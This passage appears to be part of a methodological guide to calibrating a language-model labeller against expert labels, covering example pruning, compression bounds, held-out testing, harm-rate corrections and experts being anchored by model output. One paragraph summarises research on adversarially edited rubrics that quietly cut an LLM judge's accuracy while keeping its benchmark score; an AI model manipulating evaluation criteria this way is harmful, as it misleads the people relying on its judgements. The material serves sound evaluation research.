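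The number of examples hardly mattered either. With random selection, the model scored 73.4% with one example, about 75.7% with five and 74.9% with all 32. One example used 183 tokens, and 32 used 5,479.

The choice of examples may matter unusually little in mathematics. Any worked solution shows the model how to set out its steps, so one is probably about as good as another. Each of a labeller's examples marks a particular boundary, and an example about tablets can't easily replace one about fasting. The team can check whether its own choice matters by pruning on half of the calibration set and using the other half to compare the surviving six examples with, say, 20 random sets of six. If the random sets do as well, the team can skip the 138 trials.

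### Cutting inside the examples

Pruning can also shorten individual examples. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, deleted single tokens from prompts until the text was barely readable. Their simpler method tries deleting each token in turn, from left to right, and accepts the deletion if accuracy on 200 validation items stays above 96% of the best score so far. Their more elaborate method evolves a population of prompts by copying the better ones and deleting a few random tokens from each copy.

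They tested both on six classification tasks, so these results are more relevant to labelling than the mathematics results. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | One-shot | Four-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Left-to-right deletion | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| Evolutionary search | 77.5 | 81.3 |

The gains varied widely between tasks. With four-shot prompts, evolutionary search raised accuracy from 74.0% to 93.1% at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, but only from 94.8% to 96.4% at classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

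Wang and colleagues also tried a method closer to backward elimination, which checks every possible deletion and makes the best one. On one-shot prompts, it averaged 75.3%, slightly above left-to-right deletion. But it shortened the prompts by only 8.7%, compared with 60.2%, probably because it had no tolerance and stopped as soon as no deletion helped. The tolerance they used for left-to-right deletion would be too loose for the team. In the invented case, a 96% threshold would let matches fall from 188 to 181, losing seven of the ten that the examples had added.

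The outcome also depends on arbitrary details of the procedure. When Wang and colleagues deleted tokens in random orders, different runs ended with different prompts and noticeably different accuracy. Even after the evolutionary search, accuracy on one task ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% with small changes to the template, such as other separators or signal words.

Searching token by token can be slow. Zheng and colleagues needed 10 to 48 hours for each long prompt, so they trained a model, DiffuMask, that predicts in about 45 seconds which tokens such a search would remove. On mathematics, it cut prompts from 5,399 tokens to 1,114, while accuracy went from 76.5% to 77.1%. On the news articles, it raised the accuracy of the twenty-shot prompts from 25.4% to 84.4%. Most of that improvement came from undoing the damage done by the extra examples, since the unpruned one-shot prompts had already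 reached 80.3%.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that few-shot prompts could lose an average of 65.3% of their characters while the model's output kept the same content, and that larger models tolerated the most cutting. Keeping the same output is the wrong test for calibration, because it also keeps the model's disagreements with the experts.

Token-level pruning would also make the examples almost as hard to inspect as a soft prompt, because an expert can learn little from a string of leftover words. Wang and colleagues found that pruning sometimes rescued prompts in which they had replaced the label words with random ones, which suggests that the surviving fragments can work for reasons no reader would guess from their meaning. Removing whole examples seems better for a labeller that people have to vouch for.

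### A trained editor

A model can also learn to revise the example set. In *You Only Edit Once*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do this for each new item. A search retrieves the labelled examples most similar to the item. The small model then keeps the set as it is, deletes one example, or replaces one with another candidate. Training rewarded the small model whenever the labelling model gave the right answer with the edited set.

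They tested the editor with four labelling models on three classification tasks. Average one-shot accuracy rose from 81.2% to 88.1%, and the editor improved on plain retrieval in 46 of 48 combinations of model, task and number of examples. Results on mathematics were mixed, with small losses on one benchmark.

The headline figure is weak evidence about pruning, because the prompt held only one example, which the editor could only keep or replace. The gain also came mostly from tasks that the editor had seen in training. With one example, accuracy rose by an average of 14.6 points on question types and 5.8 on encyclopedia topics, which were both training tasks, but by 0.3 on customer requests to a bank, which was not.

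The editor produces a different example set for every item, so the team would have no single set to inspect. Training one would also take many more labels than it has. But replacement is easy to borrow. After backward elimination, the team could try swapping each of the six survivors for each of the 11 discarded examples, which takes 66 more prompts and might recover a good example that went too early. (Methods such as simulated annealing search more widely, at a higher cost.)

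### What a small example set can prove

If six examples are enough for the model to reproduce the experts' labels on the other 194 replies, it has probably learned something general. Coincidence would be more plausible if the model needed 100 examples to label the other 100 correctly. Littlestone and Warmuth (1986) proved a theorem that formalises this intuition in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*.

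In *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Floyd and Warmuth (1995) say that a learner compresses its data when it can keep a few labelled items and recover the labels of all the rest from them. One of their examples is learning a rectangle from points labelled as inside or outside it. The learner keeps only the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of the inside points, and the smallest rectangle around those four labels every point correctly. They also describe a scheme that keeps exactly the items a learner got wrong, much like the loop in the invented case. That scheme relies on a guarantee that the learner will make only a limited number of mistakes, which no one has for a language model.

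To see why the theorem holds, suppose someone had picked six of the 200 replies as examples before anyone knew the labels. If the model, given this prompt, would disagree with the experts on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all replies, the chance that it matches them on all of the other 194 is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^{194}$. For $\varepsilon$ = 14.5%, this bound is about 6 in 100 trillion.

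In reality, the team picked the six after seeing the labels. It could have ended up with any of about 82 billion sets of six, and each was another opportunity for a bad prompt to match by luck. Multiplying the chance for one set by the number of sets gives an upper limit on the chance that any set would be this misleading. With $n$ items and $k$ examples, the limit is

$$\binom{n}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$$

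Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and using the fact that $1-\varepsilon\le e^{-\varepsilon}$ gives a bound on the error:

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}$$

With $n$ = 200 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the bound is 32.2% for 17 examples and 14.5% for six. Without the last simplification, the figures are 27.5% and 13.5%. Counting only the 12,376 ways of choosing six examples from the 17 would be wrong, because the labels determined which 17 replies the team chose from.

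The drop from 32% to 14.5% means that a perfect match from a prompt with six examples is better evidence than one from a prompt with 17, because the team had fewer ways to fit the shorter prompt to these particular replies. It doesn't mean that pruning halves the errors, and a shorter prompt may well lead to more of them.

The formula also assumes that the team fixed $k$ in advance and that the examples carry no other information from the calibration set. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails by itself.

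| What the team chose after seeing the results | Bound, 17 examples | Bound, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only which examples to use | 32.2% | 14.5% |
| Also how many, from 0 to 17 | 33.7% | 16.0% |
| Also their order | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Also 240 bits of explanation | over 100% | over 100% |

In backward elimination, the results determine how many examples to keep, so the second row applies, though the difference is small. The order of the examples matters more, because six examples can appear in 720 orders, and Littlestone and Warmuth multiply the number of possible sets by the number of possible orders. The team can avoid this penalty by always listing the examples by item number or in another order fixed beforehand.

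Free-text reasons make the bound useless. Floyd and Warmuth's version allows for $b$ bits of additional information, which multiply the possibilities by $2^b$. At 8 bits per character, the 240-bit limit allows 30 characters, but the expert's one-sentence reason in the tablets case has about 90. Even compressed, six such reasons would far exceed the limit. The penalty disappears if the experts write a reason for every reply when they first label it, before anyone has seen the model's answers. Each reason is then part of the data, and the team still chooses only which examples to show.

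The remaining disagreements also loosen the bound. Littlestone and Warmuth extend the theorem to a fixed number of disagreements by counting the items involved as part of the information kept. If the model with six examples still disagreed with the experts on 12 of the other 194 replies, the observed disagreement rate would be 6%, but the bound would be 39%. Better mathematics can't remove all of this gap, because, as *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) notes, the original bound is already as tight as it can be, apart from a constant factor, for some compression methods and some kinds of data.

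A fresh test gives a much stronger guarantee with the same number of labels. The team runs one finished prompt on the 200 held-out replies, which played no part in choosing it, so the formula needs no multiplier and applies with $k$ = 0. A perfect match would then limit the error to 1.5%. With 12 disagreements, the usual 95% upper limit would be just under 10%, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained or who wrote the reasons.

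## Testing the labeller on items it has not seen

In the invented case, the pruned prompt matches the experts on 186 of the 200 calibration replies, or 93%. That figure is weak evidence about the other 100,000 replies, and a perfect score wouldn't be much stronger. The prompt contains answers taken from those 200 replies. Even if each item's own example is hidden when that item is labelled, the team still chose the examples by studying the same replies. The team also tried many prompts on them, 138 in pruning alone, and kept whichever scored best. The compression bound accounts for this selection, but it is too loose to make the 93% strong evidence.

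### The best of twenty versions

Suppose the team writes 20 versions of the prompt, and every one of them would agree with the experts on exactly 87% of all replies. On a random sample of 200, luck moves each version's score up or down, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87\times 0.13}{200}}\approx 0.0238$$

or about 2.4 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best version should therefore score about 0.87 + 1.87 × 0.0238 ≈ 91.4%. The team would report 91% for a prompt that is no better than the other 19, and the extra four points would vanish on new replies.

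This calculation assumes that the versions make their mistakes independently. Real versions share a model, a codebook and most of their examples, so they tend to mislabel the same replies. An easy sample then raises all 20 scores together, which adds nothing to the excess from picking the highest. If every pair of versions has scores with correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. If mistakes were independent, one version would be right and the other wrong on about 45 of the 200 replies. If this happens on only 11, $\rho$ is about 0.75 and the excess halves, from 4.4 points to 2.2.

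Some public benchmarks may have stayed reliable through years of reuse because the models tested on them make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. They calculated that this similarity roughly quadruples the number of classifiers that researchers can safely score on the same test set. But that test set has 50,000 images, and chance moves a score on 200 replies nearly 16 times as much as a score on 50,000 images.

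*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect on sets closer in size to the team's. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four rewrites of its own instruction for a task such as classifying questions. The loop kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. By the end, the score on the selection set exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

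After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, which further exaggerates the apparent gains from the accepted ones. Suppose a new worked example truly lowers the labeller's agreement by one point, and the noise in a measured change has a standard deviation of one point. The example will look like an improvement about one time in six, and when it does, the measured gain will average about half a point.

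Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't reliably produce better final instructions in these experiments. Hu and Tang had more success measuring the gain separately. When they scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used, the estimated gain was unbiased on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Dividing the labelled items

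Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled items into a calibration set, a selection set and a held-out set, for stages they call Explore, Select and Evaluate respectively.

| Set | Share of labelled items | What the team may do with it | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 10–20% | Read disagreements, take examples, revise the prompt | Report agreement |
| Selection | 40–60% | Score a fixed list of finished prompts and pick one | Revise a prompt after seeing the scores |
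| Held-out | 20–30% | Score the chosen prompt | Choose or change anything |

These shares suit a team that mainly rewrites instructions. If the team in the invented case used 20% of its 400 replies for calibration, those 80 replies would yield only about 10 disagreements to turn into examples, at the first-pass disagreement rate. So the team uses 200 replies for both calibration and selection, and keeps the other 200 for the final test.

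The team could instead reserve some of the first 200 items for selection alone, but the benefit is uncertain. Hu and Tang tried a rule that picked the best rewrite on half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting the rewrite that scored highest on all the selection items. A separate selection set is therefore reasonable but optional, while the held-out set is essential because only it gives an unbiased measure of how well the finished prompt performs.

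Replies from the same conversation should go into the same set. Otherwise a held-out reply may be nearly identical to a worked example, and the model can label it correctly without having learned anything general.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a large study of how researchers run human evaluations, refined a labelling prompt on 26 papers and tested it on 125 others. It reports the model's labels only for questions on which the model was over 75% accurate in that test. This filter is sensible, but it reintroduces a little selection bias. If the model's true accuracy on a question is 72%, it still has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 75% in a test on 125 papers.

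### Looking at the held-out set more than once

Suppose agreement on the held-out set is 86%, just below the team's target. If the team reads the failures, adds two examples to the prompt and tests again on the same 200 replies, the second score will be a calibration score, because the team will have used those replies to write the prompt.

Scores on held-out items can reveal enough to bias a test, even if nobody reads the items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the cases for training and the other half as the holdout. They then selected measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500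 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout because the holdout had also been used to choose the measurements.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout.

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the algorithm scores it on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two scores are within a threshold of each other, the analyst gets back only the training score, and so learns merely that the two are close.
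3. If they are further apart, the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

With a threshold of four percentage points, this method prevented the false 63% result and kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. The number of questions that can safely be asked of the holdout can grow exponentially with its size, as long as few of them reveal a large gap.

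The guarantee requires far more labels than the team has. Answering $m$ questions to within $\tau$, with a failure probability of $\beta$, requires at least on the order of $\ln(m/\beta)/\tau^2$ items. Ten answers to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require about 2,100 items before including the theorem's constant factors.

A more practical approach, based on a second method from Dwork and colleagues, is for someone outside the team to keep the held-out labels and answer only "pass" or "fail", without giving a score. If the team stops at the first pass, it can have learned from the held-out set only that its earlier prompts failed, so the overall risk of a false pass is at most the sum of the risks for each attempt. If an inadequate prompt has a 1% chance of passing, five attempts have at most a 5% chance of letting one through. The score of the prompt that passes will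 still be slightly inflated, so the team should report how many attempts it made.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one pool of items both to choose prompts and to test them. They freeze a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly divide the pool in two. Each time, they weight the prompts using scores on one part and calculate a weighted score on the other. They then average the results over many divisions. This estimates how well the selection rule works, which may differ from how well the prompt the team ends up using will work. With the weighting in their main experiments, two prompts that scored 91% and 87% would get weights of 51% and 49%, so the estimate would be close to a plain average of their scores.

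### What 200 items can establish

Suppose the final prompt matches the experts on 180 of the 200 held-out replies. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true agreement, by a method that captures the truth in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval, a common choice for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

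where $\hat p$ is the observed agreement, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96. These are the intervals for an observed agreement of 90%:

| Held-out items | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labels. A set of 200 labels is enough to tell whether agreement is above 80%, but not to choose between labellers at 89% and 91%.

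A perfect score also doesn't rule out errors on other replies. With 200 fresh replies in the test, the labeller's error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, as calculated for pruning. With only 100, it could be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 3,000 wrong labels in 100,000 replies.

The figures are much less certain for the harmful replies alone. If a fifth of the held-out replies are harmful, and the labeller catches 28 of those 40, its sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it catches) would be 70%, with an interval from 55% to 82%. The team could ask the experts to label more replies that look risky, but overall agreement on such a sample wouldn't apply to the full dataset. The team would therefore have to report the results for harmful and harmless replies separately.

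Showing that calibration helped is harder still. Suppose the team also runs its original prompt, without examples, on the held-out set and gets 174 matches. The final prompt gets six more, perhaps by correcting 16 labels and spoiling 10. By the paired formula used in pruning, the gain is 3 points with a standard error of 2.5, so the interval runs from about −2 to 8. The team can report agreement of around 90%, but it can't yet claim that the examples improved it.

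### Passing one test and failing another

These intervals apply only to replies like those in the held-out set. A prompt can pass on that set and still do badly on other material, or improve on one task while getting worse at another.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added the same generic rules to the prompts for several tasks. The rules raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on extracting information in a strict format from 4 of 30 tests to 22, but lowered its score on answering questions from supplied documents, with citations, from 26 of 30 to 9. The intervals for the two document scores, 70% to 95% and 17% to 48%, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. With Llama 3 8B, the same rules raised the document score slightly, from 19 to 22.

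The study used two small models, and Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests, many of them from templates. None of the tasks involved matching expert labels. But the same problem could plausibly occur in a labeller. An instruction to be stricter about medical advice might correct the tablets case but worsen the labels on harmless replies about diet. The held-out results are therefore worth breaking down by topic, even if each topic has too few replies to provide more than a warning.

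Changes to a judge's written criteria can do more damage. The abstract of *When Rubrics Backfire* (ICLR 2026) reports natural-looking rubric edits that preserved benchmark scores while accuracy in another domain fell by up to 27.9%. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the work, shows that the largest fall came from edits selected to cause it, so it is not evidence that ordinary editing is as harmful. The judge's accuracy in the target domain dropped from 82.6% to 54.7%, while its benchmark score rose from 68.6% to 70.6%.

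Tuning rubrics only to do well on the benchmark changed accuracy in the other domain by between −4.7 and +8.1 points, with a fall in 7 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. So ordinary editing carries a much smaller risk, and the 27.9-point fall matters mostly where someone who edits the rubric has an interest in the outcome. Checking against a second benchmark didn't reduce that larger fall, and putting a few correctly labelled examples in the prompt reduced it only to 25.3 points.

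Both studies point to the same precaution, which is to draw the held-out set at random from the replies that the team means to label. If the labeller later moves to a different chatbot or another language, it needs a new test there. (Agreement can also decay over time on the same kind of material.)

### From imperfect labels to a harm rate

Even a labeller with stable error rates can give a misleading total. Suppose the team runs its first-pass labeller on 100,000 replies from a second chatbot, and it flags 10% of them. On the calibration set, that labeller had a sensitivity of 0.70. It also passed 146 of the 160 harmless replies, which is a specificity of 0.9125. If $\theta$ is the true share of harmful replies, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the labeller should flag a share

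$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the harm it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, first published in 1978:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}=\frac{0.10+0.9125-1}{0.70+0.9125-1}\approx 0.02$$

Only about 2% of the replies are harmful, a fifth of the rate implied by the raw count of flags. Of the 10,000 flagged replies, roughly 1,400 are harmful and 8,600 are false alarms. The labeller would flag 8.75% of replies even if the chatbot never gave harmful advice.

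*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model judges, estimating the two rates from human labels. The corrected estimate can be very unstable. Here its standard error is about 3.6 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about specificity, so the data are compatible with a harm rate anywhere from zero to 9%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits whether models recommend items that are in a catalogue. Its specificity for one set of films was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that set were below zero.

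The correction also assumes that the error rates on the labelled replies apply to the new ones. If the second chatbot's harmless replies are slightly harder to recognise, and specificity is really 0.90, false alarms alone account for the whole 10% and the true harm rate is zero. This drop of 1.25 points in specificity is far too small to detect with 160 harmless replies, but it would change the estimate from 2,000 harmful replies to none.

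*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing error rates between two models can reverse their ranking. The correction divides by $J=q_1+q_0-1$, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for a useless one, so the bias from any mismatch in error rates grows in proportion to $1/J$. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to mathematics questions, $J$ was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's. For biology questions, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. A biology comparison that used one model's error rates for both put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded the right answer. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating and reporting $J$ separately for each model, which takes up much of the labelling effort that sharing was meant to save.

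Prediction-powered inference takes a different route. It needs expert labels for a random sample of the very replies that the total is about, but it doesn't need the two error rates. The team averages the model's labels over the full dataset and subtracts the model's average error on the sample:

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of replies the model flags, $m$ is the sample size, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the model's and the experts' labels for reply $j$, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose the experts label 200 random replies from the second chatbot and find 4 harmful, while the model flags 20. The model flags 16 more than the experts, or 8% of the sample, so with $\hat p$ = 10% the estimate is 10% − 8% = 2%.

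In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods and prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance. They also analyse a tuned version, which starts from the experts' average and uses the model only as far as it helps:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of the sample that the experts call harmful, and $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the share that the model flags. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's labels. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that their formulas give for the first-pass labeller with 200 random expert labels and 100,000 model labels.

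| Method | 2% of replies harmful | 20% of replies harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.32 | 3.76 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| Expert labels alone | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.96 | 2.26 |

When harm is rare, the team would do better to ignore the labeller than to use either standard correction, because the false alarms add more noise than the extra 100,000 labels remove. The tuned version sets $\lambda$ to about 0.14 and helps only as much as 18 more expert labels would. Where a fifth of the replies are harmful, the same labeller helps as much as about 110 more expert labels would. These figures come from large-sample formulas, which are less reliable for a sample with four harmful replies, but the difference between the two cases is too large for that to explain it. A labeller this prone to false alarms may still be useful for finding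 harmful replies to read, even if it adds almost nothing to an estimate of how many there are.

Labelling errors can distort regressions as well as averages. Fang and colleagues simulated a regression in which random labelling errors in the predictor shrank the estimated slope from 0.49 to 0.29, which would make a real relationship look much weaker. They list free software that corrects such analyses, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

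All these corrections treat the experts' labels as the truth. Prediction-powered inference also fails if the labelled sample isn't random, or if it helped to shape the prompt. The team therefore can't use the calibration set, because it tuned the prompt to make few errors there and the correction would be wrong for the other replies. If the team has the experts check more flagged replies than unflagged ones, it must record each reply's chance of being picked and weight the labels accordingly, as the dsl package does.

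## When the human reference depends on the model

If the model influenced the experts' labels, its agreement with them is partly agreement with its own output, and neither a larger test set nor a statistical correction will reveal this. In the invented case, the three experts labelled all 400 replies before seeing any model output. That protects their first labels, but the model can still influence the experts when they revisit the disagreements, approve a written reason or revise the codebook.

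### Seeing the model's label first

Teams often try to save time by having a model propose labels for people to check. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority vote set the final labels. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

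The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when the workers couldn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the screen displayed them. GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. The number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. Agreement among the workers also increased, with all five choosing 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when unaided and up to 38% when they could see them, so a human ceiling measured on such labels would be higher too.

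Part of the increase may reflect real help, since a suggestion can point out a theme that a tired reader missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent ground truth to check this against. Their workers were not experts, the task was deliberately ambiguous, and the suggestions didn't save time.

Experts can also be anchored by a model's answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's answers and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

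In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of them. They did so more often when they thought no source supported the system's answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23). The researchers didn't assign support at random, so some of this gap may come from questions where the wrong answer was harder to rule out.

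The physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the system's, as the experts in the invented case do. A blind first label therefore doesn't protect the second look from the model's influence. Whether the second look improves the labels depends largely on who tends to be right when the two disagree. Among the cases where only one of them was right, the system was right in 171 and the physician in 48. In the invented case the experts are right more often, with 17 model errors and 4 expert errors. If the three experts switched to the model's label at the physicians' rates (64% of the time when wrong and 35% when right), they would correct two or three of their errors and replace about six correct labels with wrong ones. The reference would become less accurate, even though agreement would rise by eight or nine replies.

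### Approving the model's reasons

A model's explanation can persuade people more than its label does. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify short extracts from news articles as left, centre or right. The participants then saw a GPT-4 model's label with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, and classified the extracts again. Those shown the longer explanations had about three times the odds of changing their classification compared with those shown the shorter ones. Participants became more confident whether or not the model's label matched the publisher's known leaning, and it matched only about 42% of the time. The two groups saw different labels for 8 of the 60 articles, so the length of the explanation may not account for the whole difference in switching.

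In the tablets case, the model's reason was the danger of a sudden rebound. An expert who checks that reason will approve it because it is true, even though it wasn't the experts' own. After reading it many times, the expert may come to accept advice to taper the dose alone, as a labeller relying on that reason might. The expert and the labeller would then agree on a standard that nobody chose. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that errors compound when a team calibrates a judge on labels that the judge has already influenced. Asking experts to write their own reason before they read the model's is a simple precaution.

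### Re-checking only the disagreements

Suppose the experts review the 26 disagreements knowing what the model said, and change nine of their labels to match. Four of the changes correct real mistakes, such as the misread ibuprofen dose. The other five are on the unsettled replies, including the two-day fast, where the experts have no firm view and accept the model's answer.

| | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
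|---|---|---|
| Original expert labels | 87% | 0.60 |
| After correcting the 4 slips | 89% | 0.67 |
| After also giving way on the 5 unsettled replies | 91.5% | 0.75 |

The model's labels are identical in all three rows. Correcting the slips was legitimate, but the last 2.5 points come from settling every open question in the model's favour.

Agreement can't fall in a review like this, because each of the 26 replies either stays a disagreement or becomes an agreement. If the experts decided each reply by coin toss, agreement would rise to 93.5% on average.

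Nobody rereads the 174 replies on which the experts and the model agreed. One of those replies might recommend St John's wort for low mood to a user who takes the contraceptive pill, which the herb can make less effective. If both the experts and the model overlooked this, the reply counts as a success.

Suppose the team also rereads 40 of the 174 agreements, chosen at random, and finds that two have the wrong label. This suggests about nine such errors among all 174. Correcting those nine and the four slips would leave the model matching the experts on 169 replies, or 84.5%, which is lower than before any corrections. The same experts, equally willing to change their minds, could have raised agreement to 89% or lowered it to 84.5%, depending on which replies they reread.

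### Mistakes that models do find

Refusing to reopen the experts' labels would also be a mistake, because models find many human errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) took 160 items from each of four public datasets in which people had judged whether a text was factually consistent with its source. Four models, including GPT-4, labelled the items with four prompts each, and the researchers averaged the results. Two experts from the research team then relabelled the items on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label. They saw the items in random order, without either answer.

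The experts' agreement was modest at first (Fleiss' kappa of 0.49), but discussing their differences raised it to 0.85. The table shows how often the models disputed a label and how often the experts found it wrong.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact-checking (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
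| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

About 84 of the roughly 182 disputed labels were therefore wrong. The experts sided with the original label slightly more often than with the models, which is some reassurance that they judged independently. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. But the experts relabelled only items where the models disagreed with the original label, so any errors the models shared with that label remained. The error rates in the table are therefore minimum figures for these samples, and GPT-4's improvement is probably overstated. GPT-4o, which had no part in choosing the items to re-check, improved almost as much, from 74% to 83%, but it probably shares many of GPT-4's mistakes, so its improvement is limited confirmation of GPT-4's. DeBERTa-v3, a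 small model trained on the original kind of labels, fell from second to eighth place out of nine.

More recent studies support the general point. Chanda and colleagues' 110 corrected answers came from specialists, most of them with at least four years' experience after residency. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used models to help clean up labels that language experts at Duolingo had given to short sentences. The labels recorded, for example, whether the speaker must be an adult. The models helped find cases that the annotators had overlooked, but it is harder to tell how many of the old labels were mistakes, because the team also changed its guidelines. For the labels "male" and "female", kappa between the old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Such a large difference between languages looks more like the result of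 changed guidelines than of annotators' mistakes.

So a model's disagreement with a label justifies rechecking the label but is weak grounds for changing it. Simply letting people edit a model's labels may add little. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants (2025)* cites an experiment on search results in which such editing had no obvious benefit over fully automatic labelling.

### One model family in several roles

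The chatbot, the labeller and the model that drafts the reasons may all come from one company. The labeller could then overrate text that resembles its own. This is difficult to test for, since a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the difference is 2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain the difference.

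All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Revealing each answer's author reduced the average difference by only 0.09 places, so the cause is more likely the style or reasoning of the text than the author's name.

When judges scored each answer separately, as most labellers do, the results were mixed. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 points less. These figures also depend on how strict each judge is. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, allowed for strictness in an analysis of 7,489 judgements. Judges were still somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, but the models' ranking barely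 changed.

The preference can also extend to a different model from the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four older open-weight families compare answers in pairs. They write the average support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

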